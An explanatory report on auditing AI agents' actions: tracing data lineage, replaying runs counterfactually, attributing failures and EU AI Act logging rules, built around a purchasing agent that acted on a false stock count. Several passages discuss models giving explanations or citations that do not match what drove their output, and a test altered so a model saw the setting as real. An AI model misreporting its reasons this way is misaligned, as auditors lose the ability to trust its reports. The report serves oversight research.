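| Instrumented | The agent's software logged it during the run | The run used the result of `get_stock` |
| Inferred | A person, a model or a test established it afterwards | The order depended on the 12 |
| Declared | The agent reported it | "I ordered 1,188 because stock was 12" |
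| Derived | Software computed it from other links in the graph | The 12 may have contributed to the agent's conclusion that stock was low |

Declared links, which the model reports itself, are the weakest because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions. The agent's written reasoning, including the reasoning an auditor can look up in PROV-AGENT, is also declared, because the model wrote it and it may not match how the model reached its answer.

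More detailed logging therefore can't answer every question. An ordinary log of calls already shows which results a run used, and recording every token would add no evidence that any of those results changed the action. Wang and colleagues would rather spend the money on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the claims. This is sound advice if the log includes the contents of the calls. OpenTelemetry doesn't record them by default, so a replay would have no stock count to start from.

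The survey reports three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed tracing with several uses of it, such as debugging, blocking unsafe actions and auditing.
- No benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action.
- Few works report any protection of traces against later alteration.

The evidence for the missing benchmark is stronger than the evidence for the lack of combined systems. Wang and colleagues rated each benchmark and applied a fixed rule to the ratings, but their table of systems lists only each system's main use, so it could understate what some systems do. Both findings apply only to works that could be reached from the 15 starting points.

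### Joining the trace to the lineage

The stock case now has two incomplete histories. The agent's trace runs from the 12 to the order, and the OpenLineage event runs from the box tally to the stock table. To connect them, the tool result needs to include the identifier and version of the record it came from. The span for the stock lookup could look like this:

```json
{
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
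  "gen_ai.tool.name": "get_stock",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"part": "V-204"},
  "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"pieces": 12},
  "record.dataset": "postgres://ops-db:5432/ops.purchasing.stock",
  "record.key": "V-204",
  "record.version": 318
}
```

The last three fields are invented for this example. The version is a counter that goes up by one whenever a program writes to the row. If the table's history also stores the ID of the run that wrote each version, the auditor can follow the chain:

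| Auditor starts with | Looks in | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| The order for 1,188 | Agent trace | A stock lookup that returned 12 from version 318 of the row for V-204 |
| Version 318 | History of the stock table | A write at 09:10 by the run whose ID starts with 0198d3a2 |
| The run ID | Lineage catalogue | `copy_stock_counts`, which copied `boxes` into `pieces` unchanged |

The tool, not the model, has to add these fields, because a model could copy a version number incorrectly or make one up, and the link would then be only declared. The harness can remove the fields before passing the result to the model, since the model doesn't need them to place an order.

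Without the record identifier, the trace shows only that a tool called `get_stock` returned 12. The tool might add up stock from two warehouses, and a developer might have changed its code since March. The auditor would have to find the version of the code that ran that morning and work out which tables it queried.

Without the version, the auditor has to rely on the time and the value. Suppose a clerk had mistyped the count as 12 at 09:05 and corrected it at 09:08. If the agent read a cached copy at 09:14, it could have received either the clerk's 12 or the copying job's. The order would be the same either way, but the clerk's mistake has already been fixed, while the copying job may have miscounted thousands of parts.

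The same fields also allow a search from the data to the decisions that used it. Once the team that owns the copying job finds the bug, it can list every row version the job wrote and search the agents' traces for them. The team would find the order for V-204 without waiting for someone to notice the 1,188 unwanted parts.

Traces of document searches can also omit which version of a document the agent received. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for retrieval, a developer who opts in to recording the returned documents should include at least an ID and a relevance score for each. A trace with only those fields could show that the agent received wiki page `doc_123` with a score of 0.95, but not whether it received Monday's text or Tuesday's. Because those fields are only the minimum, a developer could already add a revision number.

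*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) distinguishes a complete trace from a sufficient one. A complete trace contains what a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision, including references to the evidence and the checks performed. A sufficient trace also shows that the evidence justified the decision at the time, given how authoritative, recent and consistent it was. A complete trace can show that the evidence did not justify the decision, for instance if the agent acted on an outdated count.

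The 09:14 run shows that evidence can be wrongly judged sufficient. The count was recent and came from the company's official stock table, and nothing else the agent read contradicted it, so an auditor without the lineage could reasonably conclude that the order was justified.

### When the agent writes the records

Agents also write records that later runs read. Suppose that after placing its order on 2 March, the purchasing agent saves a note in its memory: "V-204 nearly ran out. Keep 20% extra." The 09:30 correction fixes the stock table but not the note. On 9 March the agent reads the note and orders 240 extra pieces, although every stock count it reads that day is correct.

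The note is an upstream record of the second order, and so is the faulty count behind it. A lineage graph that treats the whole memory as one item would show this, with arrows following the data:

```text
agent memory -> purchasing agent -> agent memory
```

This creates a loop in the graph. An auditor who traces the second order back to the agent's memory finds that the agent both read and wrote that memory. The graph doesn't show which run came first or which note affected which order. Other tables can create loops too, such as a list of open orders that the agent reads and adds to.

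The loop disappears if each version of the memory is a separate item, and each run is too:

```text
memory v1 -> run of 2 March -> memory v2 -> run of 9 March -> memory v3
```

A run can read only versions that already exist, and every write creates a new version. If every run finishes reading before it writes, each step back along the arrows goes to an earlier moment, so the auditor can never return to the starting point. The auditor can trace the 240 extra pieces back to the run of 9 March, then to version 2 of the memory, the run of 2 March, version 318 of the stock count, and finally the copying job and the box tally.

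An agent might save a note, read it again ten minutes later and act on it, all within one run. If the graph treats the run as a single item, that item has both written and read the same version of the note, which creates a loop. Treating each tool call and each model call as a separate item removes the loop, because the call that saved the note finished before the call that read it began. PROV-AGENT and AgentTrails both work at this level. PROV-AGENT records separate data, a separate tool call and a separate decision for each printed layer. AgentTrails links a call only to earlier ones, so a repeated action appears as several items in a row.

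This depends on the memory store keeping versions. Some stores keep each note under a fixed name and overwrite it. In that case, Wang and colleagues class the link between an old note and its replacement as inferred, because the log doesn't establish it. The simplest remedy is for the store to give every write a new version number and for the harness to log that number at every read, as with the stock count.

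Versions show the order of events, but they don't narrow down the sources of a note. When the agent wrote "V-204 nearly ran out", it had read the stock count, the target and the supplier note, and the trace links the new note to all of them. If every run reads ten records and the previous note, then replaces that note, the note has 500 possible sources after 50 runs, most of which probably had no effect on it.

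The harness could ask the agent to list the record versions behind each note. The list would be a declared link, but the harness could compare it with the trace and reject any version the agent had not read. This would catch invented sources but not a real source the agent left out, so the auditor should keep the full list of reads as well.

Agents also write wiki pages, tickets and configuration files, which people and other agents read without access to the writer's memory. An auditor needs the trace of the run to see what the agent based the text on, so each revision should include the run's ID. The company also has to keep the trace for as long as anyone might rely on the text. A wiki page can stay in use for years after a monitoring system has deleted the trace of the run that produced it.

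## Can anyone show that a particular record caused the action?

Joining the trace and the lineage lets the auditor follow the order for 1,188 pieces back to the count of 12, and from there to the copying job. This shows what the agent read before it ordered, but not that it would have acted differently with a correct count. In the fake-news experiment that Ren and colleagues report, most of the items that reached a trading decision apparently did not change the trade.

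To show that a record caused an action, an auditor needs to test whether the agent would still have acted as it did if the record had been correct and everything else had stayed the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. It calls for researchers to carry out the test by restoring the agent to a point partway through the run, changing only the suspect part of what it has seen, and letting it continue. Anthropic did something similar when it altered a transcript to make it clearer to Claude that the setting was real.

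Such tests are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders check 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

### Two records that both say 12

The simple test can break down when a false value has more than one copy. Suppose the copying job also wrote 12 to the finance system, and the purchasing agent orders if either system shows a shortage:

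| Stock table | Finance system | Does the agent order? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 12 | Yes |
| 12 | 1,200 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | No |

A simple test counts a record as a cause of an action if correcting that record would have prevented the action. Suppose an agent places an order, and either of two wrong records would have been enough to trigger it. Correcting only one would not have stopped the order, so by this test neither record caused it, even though correcting both would have prevented it.

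*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) solves this problem for database queries. A record is a *counterfactual cause* of a result if removing it makes the result disappear. It is an *actual cause* if it would be a counterfactual cause after some possibly empty set of other records was removed. Its *responsibility* is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest such set. A counterfactual cause has k = 0, so its responsibility is 1.

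The stock case involves correcting records instead of removing them, but the same formula applies. Correcting either the finance record or the stock record makes the other decisive, so k is 1 for each and each scores 1/2. In the earlier query for valves with a customer order larger than the stock, the stock row scores 1 and the two customer orders score 1/2 each.

If the agent ordered only when both systems showed a shortage, correcting either record would prevent the order, so each would score 1. The scores are therefore not shares of the blame. They also don't measure legal responsibility, which a company can bear without proof of cause. If one run of the copying job wrote ten false copies and the agent needed only one of them to place the order, each copy would score 1/10 and look minor. If the auditor instead treated everything that run wrote as a single possible cause, one correction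 would prevent the order and the run would score 1. Grouping records this way requires lineage, because two records that both contain 12 could have got it from different sources.

Meliou and colleagues give the example of a user who looks up the genres of films by directors named Burton. The user expects Tim Burton's fantasy and horror films but also gets "Music" and "Musical". The lineage of those two results contains 137 rows, too many to read. For "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton have the highest score, 1/3, from which the user can see that the query mixed up several people. The user decides which records count as possible causes, so an auditor who rules out the stock table at the start will not find a cause there with this method.

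A database can calculate which records caused a query's result because the query follows fixed rules. Even so, Meliou and colleagues proved that calculating responsibility is NP-hard for some queries, so no known method stays fast as the data grows. An agent has no such rules to analyse, so the auditor has to run it. If ten records are suspect and each can be left as read or corrected, there are 1,024 combinations to test, and each needs many runs.

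### Running the agent again

An AI model can respond differently to the same input, so the agent might place an order in one run and ask a manager in the next. A single rerun with the corrected count therefore proves little. The auditor has to compare how often the agent orders under each count:

1. Restore everything the agent had received before the stock lookup, including its instructions and the target of 1,200.
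2. Replace the ordering tool with a stand-in that records the order without buying anything.
3. Have the lookup return 12, and run the agent to the end 100 times.
4. Have the lookup return 1,200, change nothing else, and run the agent another 100 times.

The results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Count returned | Runs with an order | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% |
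| 1,200 | 3 of 100 | 1% to 8% |

This would be strong evidence that the false count makes this agent far more likely to order. It would be weaker evidence about the original run, which happened only once. At most about 3 runs in 100 would have produced an order whatever the count was, so at least 93 of the 96 orders that followed the false count, or 97%, depended on it. If the original run was like the replays, the order that morning very probably depended on the false count too. If the replays had instead produced 60 orders with the false count and 40 with the true one, the same calculation would show only that at least 20 of the 60 depended on the false count, and the auditor could conclude very little about any single run.

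The result also doesn't show that the count was the only cause. The target of 1,200 would pass the same test, because the agent would have ordered nothing if the target had been 12. But the target was correct. Replay identifies the records that affected the action, but the auditor still needs their history to find out which were wrong.

Canale and Soulis (2026) show in *ReplayRCA* why step 3 matters even when the agent is already known to have ordered after reading 12. They built a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and where some policies and package labels are out of date. When an agent fails a task, another AI model picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, it does the same with the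 agent's original action.

When Canale and Soulis replayed a randomly chosen step with no correction, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations, although every original run had failed. Without this placebo, a useless correction would have seemed to cause those successes. In one case, a proposed correction led to no successes in five attempts, while the agent's original action led to three.

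*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If an agent recovers by luck in a quarter of its runs, a step tested with five independent attempts would meet that standard about three times in four.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software for such experiments. It can replace a tool's result (the change the stock case needs), an action, the agent's history or the model. It can also change nothing and let the model decide again. Shah warns that deciding again at an early step also means deciding again at every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. The software therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome.

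Shah uses Shapley values for causes that work together. These values average a step's effect over the possible combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps had to go wrong together, the software assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero. Unlike responsibility scores, Shapley values add up to the total effect, which was 0.91 in this case. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

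The auditor also has to undo everything the false record had already changed. The agent's second order, on 9 March, included 240 extra pieces because of a note from 2 March that V-204 had nearly run out. If the auditor corrects the old count but leaves the note in place, the agent will probably still order the extra pieces, and the false count will appear to have had no effect on the order. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of what an agent sees from the total effect, which includes changes the error made elsewhere. To measure the total effect, the auditor has to restart the agent from 2 March, before it wrote the note.

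### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Models normally choose each token partly at random. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable next token, so the same input should give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this with Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download. The lab sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

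The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. The purchasing agent's decision at 09:14 could therefore have depended on how many other customers were using the model, which its trace wouldn't normally record.

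Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Others have since worked on the cost:

- vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, adopted the approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%.
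- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing it where necessary, only for the requests that need this.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the calculations instead of rewriting them, and processes 15% to 324% more text than the rewritten version in the same time.
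- *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server software has to be repeatable too, since it can split up the same prompt in different ways.

The percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. According to *LLM-42*, in January 2026 developers used repeatable output mostly for debugging and verification, and seldom for live services. To repeat an output at temperatures above zero, the software also has to save the seed, the number that starts the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from rounding, so solving one doesn't solve the other.

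If the company turns on repeatable output only after the incident, the replays will match each other but may not match the original run, because nobody knows the batch size at 09:14. Shah reports that a model running on one's own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, produces exactly the same output each time. That setup would have helped the audit only if the purchasing agent had been using it on the day of the incident.

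### When every replay agrees and all are wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in the software around the model. They took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. To rule out variation from an AI model, they replaced it with a program that follows fixed rules. They then restored each snapshot five times and compared the copies with each other and with the original run:

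| Chance that a tool fails | States where all five copies agreed | States where the copies differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| 20% | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The snapshots passed a check of their content hashes, but they omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. An auditor who compared the resulting replays only with one another would have trusted all of them. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the random-number position, every copy matched the original.

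The practical damage is unclear, because the final result of the task was the same in every case and the experiment didn't test whether such differences change what an AI model does. As an easy remedy, the auditor should run the agent with everything unchanged and compare the result with the original trace before altering any record.

Replay also needs the original model, and providers withdraw old versions. The auditor can then run only a successor, which may respond quite differently to the same false count. On 20 of Canale and Soulis's late-delivery tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 failures that recurred reliably on replay. Qwen 3.8 Flash attempted those tasks and 50 others, three times each, and produced none. An auditor who replayed DeepSeek's failures with Qwen might conclude that the outdated policies in those tasks were harmless. Successive versions from one provider may be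 more alike, but the auditor can't assume so.

A company that uses a downloadable model can keep a copy of the model and the software that ran it. A customer of a hosted model usually can't, and has to run the replays before the provider withdraws that version of the model.

### Removing parts of the input

Replaying whole runs is expensive, and researchers have developed cheaper ways to estimate which parts of the input mattered. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines this task, context attribution, as giving each part of the input a score for its contribution to the response. Many of the newer methods build on or compare themselves with ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes how it works:

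- Divide the input into parts, such as sentences or records.
- Leave out different combinations of parts, and each time calculate how probable the recorded response would have been.
- Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the parts that were present. The weight of each part in the formula is its score.

ContextCite needs 64 passes through the model. This takes much less compute than 200 full runs of an agent, because each pass only scores existing text and runs no tools. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide.

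*Tokengeist* extends attribution to agents by tracing a response back to the message behind it, and that message back to earlier ones. It tested several scoring methods on simulated customer-service conversations, using a measure where 100 means no missed links and no false ones. ContextCite's method scored 55.3 with one model and 54.0 with another. A method based on the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier text) scored 52.3 and 50.0 with a single pass. Either method would leave an auditor with many wrong or missing links. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to reduce the computation further, and works out how many model calls are enough to estimate the effect of removing each part of the context.

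Even a perfect estimate of that effect wouldn't tell the auditor what the agent would have done with a different stock count. If the count is removed from the input, the agent has nothing to subtract from 1,200 and probably won't order 1,188 pieces. The same would happen if the 12 had been correct, so removal shows only that the agent relied on having a count.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) measured this weakness on the related problem of telling whether an answer came from a passage given to the model or from its training. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random answer from a passage above a random answer from training, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing single passages scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The paper's explanation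 is that removing a passage takes away support from every possible answer at once, instead of making the model choose between them.

The usual quality checks for these methods can hide the problem because they also rely on removal. One check removes the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the probability of the response falls. A method could do very well on this check and still not distinguish a false 12 from a true one. For stock counts, it is better to replace the 12 with 1,200 and compare the probability of the recorded order in the two cases. This would take little computation and could serve as a first screen before a full replay.

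### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Developers often ask an AI model to read a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. The benchmark Who&When tested this in 2025 with 184 failed runs, in which people had labelled the earliest decisive mistake. According to Shah, the best method at the time found the right step in only about 14% of the runs.

Scores have risen a good deal since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked 12 models to name the step. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, had a model work out which steps relied on which earlier ones, and then check whether each had used its sources properly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs that include everything each agent received. The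 best results are:

| Failed runs | Right step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated automatically | 54.0% | BLADE (Guo and colleagues) |
| Who&When, longer hand-crafted runs | 39.3% | Asking Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 33.3% | An agent that reruns suspect steps (Chen and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, one subset | 80.9% | BLADE (Guo and colleagues) |

The 39.3% is probably 11 runs out of 28, since all of Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-crafted runs are multiples of 1/28. A sample that small makes the figure imprecise.

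The 80.9% comes from much easier material. *Who&When Pro* takes successful runs, replays them up to a chosen step and plants an error there. The error's location is therefore known for certain, but planting it can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such clues in Who&When Pro. In another set of planted errors, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Before running their tests, however, Guo and colleagues removed fields that gave away the planted step. Natural failures can have patterns too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs.

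The labels are open to dispute. When Chen and colleagues' annotators independently labeled the decisive step, their agreement score was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-causing steps in each run instead of one.

Two of the results bear on what a company should record. Chen and colleagues' standard method found the right step in 30% of the runs when it had full traces, but in only 19% when they hid what the agents had received. Guo and colleagues found that knowing which steps depended on which helped little by itself, changing accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points on four sets of runs. Checking how each step used its sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. In one of their examples, a program correctly reports that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and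 Honolulu, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the answer to its source would lead to the program's correct output, because the error lies in how the agent read it.

These benchmarks aren't designed for the stock case, because they look for an agent's mistake and the purchasing agent made none. A model asked to name the faulty step would have to choose the lookup or the order, and neither answer leads to the copying job.

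Canale and Soulis avoid disputed labels by scoring a diagnosis on whether it helps the agent succeed. The best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although its lead over the other models could be chance. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models most often, choosing the same step on 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. A repair can also succeed without identifying the original cause. In the stock case, making the agent check the shelf would have prevented the order, but the false 12 would still have been in the table.

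### The agent's own explanation

The agent's trace may include a reason, such as "I ordered 1,188 because stock was 12". Wang and colleagues class this as a declared link. There is evidence that such statements can leave out what drove the output.

A model's written answer can be a poor guide to the information the model holds. When Zheng and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to name the faulty step in the automatically generated runs, it was right 12.7% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found the step 47.6% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because the model was judging other agents' runs and the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

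An explanation can also omit how a record was presented. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A model that explained its action by repeating the claim would leave out where the claim appeared, even though that strongly affected its behaviour.

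Asking the agent for its reason a month later is less reliable. The model has no memory of the original run except the trace, so its answer is a new interpretation of that trace. The accuracy figures for naming a faulty step are a rough guide to how far to trust such an interpretation.

The explanation is still useful because the auditor can test it. If the agent ordered because stock was 12, it should rarely order when the lookup returns 1,200. If it keeps ordering, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and the auditor should look at the other records the agent read, such as the supplier note.

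## What does EU law require AI systems to record?

An auditor needs the inputs an agent received to replay its run, and old versions of the records to trace those inputs. A company may have no business reason to keep either. The EU's AI Act gives some companies a legal reason by requiring certain AI systems to record events automatically. The European Commission publishes the Act online, with separate pages for *Article 12* on logging, *Article 26* on the duties of users, *Article 73* on incidents and *Article 86* on explanations.

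Under the Act, the provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose:

- **Regulated products (Annex I).** The system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.
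- **Listed uses (Annex III).** The system's intended purpose falls within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice.

The purchasing agent that ordered 1,188 unneeded parts is in neither group. An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan is in the second, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The Annex III entry covers the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies. Letters of credit normally go to businesses, so the bank's agent that approves them is probably outside the list.

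Most agents that manage infrastructure also fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's introductory text is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI agent that wrote DNS entries, as AWS's conventional automation does, would probably not qualify, even though an error could take thousands of services offline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the category further by excluding systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

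A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk even though Annex III lists its use. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so a provider would find it hard to exempt a credit-scoring agent.

The Act does not have a separate category for agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting credit scoring among five agents that each do a harmless part. Final guidelines were expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The Commission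 acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A lender could also instruct a general-purpose agent to score applicants. Under Article 25, the lender then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to make sure that the system can keep the required logs. Since the July amendments, the original developer has to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

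### When the duties start

No company has to comply with Article 12 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Articles 73 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, logging and retention rules for the uses in Annex III |
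| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products |

Articles 73 and 86, in the first row, probably have no practical effect before December 2027. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists both as applying since August 2026, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a credit-scoring agent on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same agent sold after the deadline are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the AI model inside an agent is a significant change. The answer could determine how long the exemption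 lasts in practice, because agents have to move to new models when model providers withdraw old ones.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It does not list those events for most systems. Instead, it gives three purposes, and the system must be able to record the events relevant to them:

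- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The level of traceability must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. This lets the same article cover both exam-marking and border-control systems, but it leaves each provider to decide what to log, at least until there are standards or court rulings.

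Only remote biometric identification has a specific list. This covers systems that recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. They must be able to log at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Even this list does not require a record of the input when the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, because there is no match. It also requires a reference to the database but not to the version searched. Suppose a police force wrongly labels a photograph, the system matches a passer-by to it, and a clerk corrects the label that afternoon. The log would contain the camera image and the name of the database, but an auditor who opened the database a month later would see only the corrected label.

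### Do other systems have to log their inputs?

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" an AI system, on the basis of which the system produces an output. This covers a stock count or an applicant's income that an agent looks up. Article 12 uses the term only for biometric systems, so a provider could reasonably conclude that other systems don't have to log their inputs.

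The purposes support the opposite reading. If a credit-scoring agent refuses loans because a program has written monthly incomes into the field for annual income, the system presents a risk, but nobody could identify that situation from a log that contains only times and refusals. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets the article this way. It recommends logging each decision and treats the log as a means of identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

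The second reading is stronger for an agent that makes decisions about people, because a log without the inputs would serve its purposes badly. But this reading is inferred from the log's purposes, and a court could still prefer the narrower one.

The case that the law requires logging record versions is weaker. Article 12 doesn't mention them, and the AAI Institute's advice on versioning concerns datasets used for training or as reference data. A provider that logged "annual income: €3,000" would have a good argument that it had done enough, even though an auditor couldn't tell from that entry which write produced the figure.

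The rules on data quality have a similar gap. Article 10 requires providers to document where training data came from, which is a lineage duty, but it covers the data used to develop the system, not the records the system reads in operation. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that this input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative", to the extent that they control it. That requirement does not mention accuracy, age or origin, and an applicant's income is relevant to a loan even if the figure is three years old or wrong by a factor of twelve.

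Article 12 also leaves some doubt about whether a recording option that is off by default is enough. OpenTelemetry's format, for example, doesn't record tool results by default. A system with that setting off still "technically allows" the recording of the income it read, but its logs would never contain the figure. The word "automatic" suggests that the legislators expected more than an unused option, so a cautious provider would turn the setting on before delivery.

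### Six months of logs

The provider and the deployer of a high-risk system must each keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to the provider and Article 26(6) to the deployer. They must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

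The six-month minimum would have covered the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, but not the break-in of January 2026, which Anthropic identified only in August. Neither case involved a high-risk use, but they show how long discovery can take. The Act gives no figure beyond the minimum, so a provider could argue about what period is "appropriate" for a 25-year loan.

The duty also covers only logs, not the data they refer to. If the credit-scoring agent's log contains a snapshot number instead of the applicant's income, a lender that uses BigQuery can keep the log for the required six months and still lose the income after seven days. Copying the income into the log avoids this, but data protection law then applies to the copy too.

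Who controls the logs depends on how the lender obtained the agent. With a hosted agent, the provider may hold the trace while the lender holds the income table and its history. Both can comply fully while each holds only part of what an auditor needs. Article 25, as amended in July, requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The agreement could oblige a supplier to pass on record versions, but Article 25 does not require this.

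### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

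| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a report can still be on time even if nobody notices the harmful action for a year. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. "Reasonable likelihood" is a much lower standard than an investigator would try to meet with 200 replays, and it concerns the AI system as a whole. The Act doesn't require the provider to establish which record caused the action before it reports, although it must then investigate.

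The deployer often learns of the harm before the provider does. It must inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 73 also prohibits the provider from altering the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has told the authorities. Retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears would probably break this rule, but running the agent again on a separate copy should not.

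The rule protects the AI system, but the evidence may be in the data. A table of applicants' incomes, for example, is probably not part of the AI system that reads it. A clerk could correct the table a minute after an incident, and other programs could keep overwriting it for the full 15 days, without altering the system. The agent's own memory is harder to classify because it is stored data that also shapes every later run. A provider that cleared it after an incident might well be altering the system.

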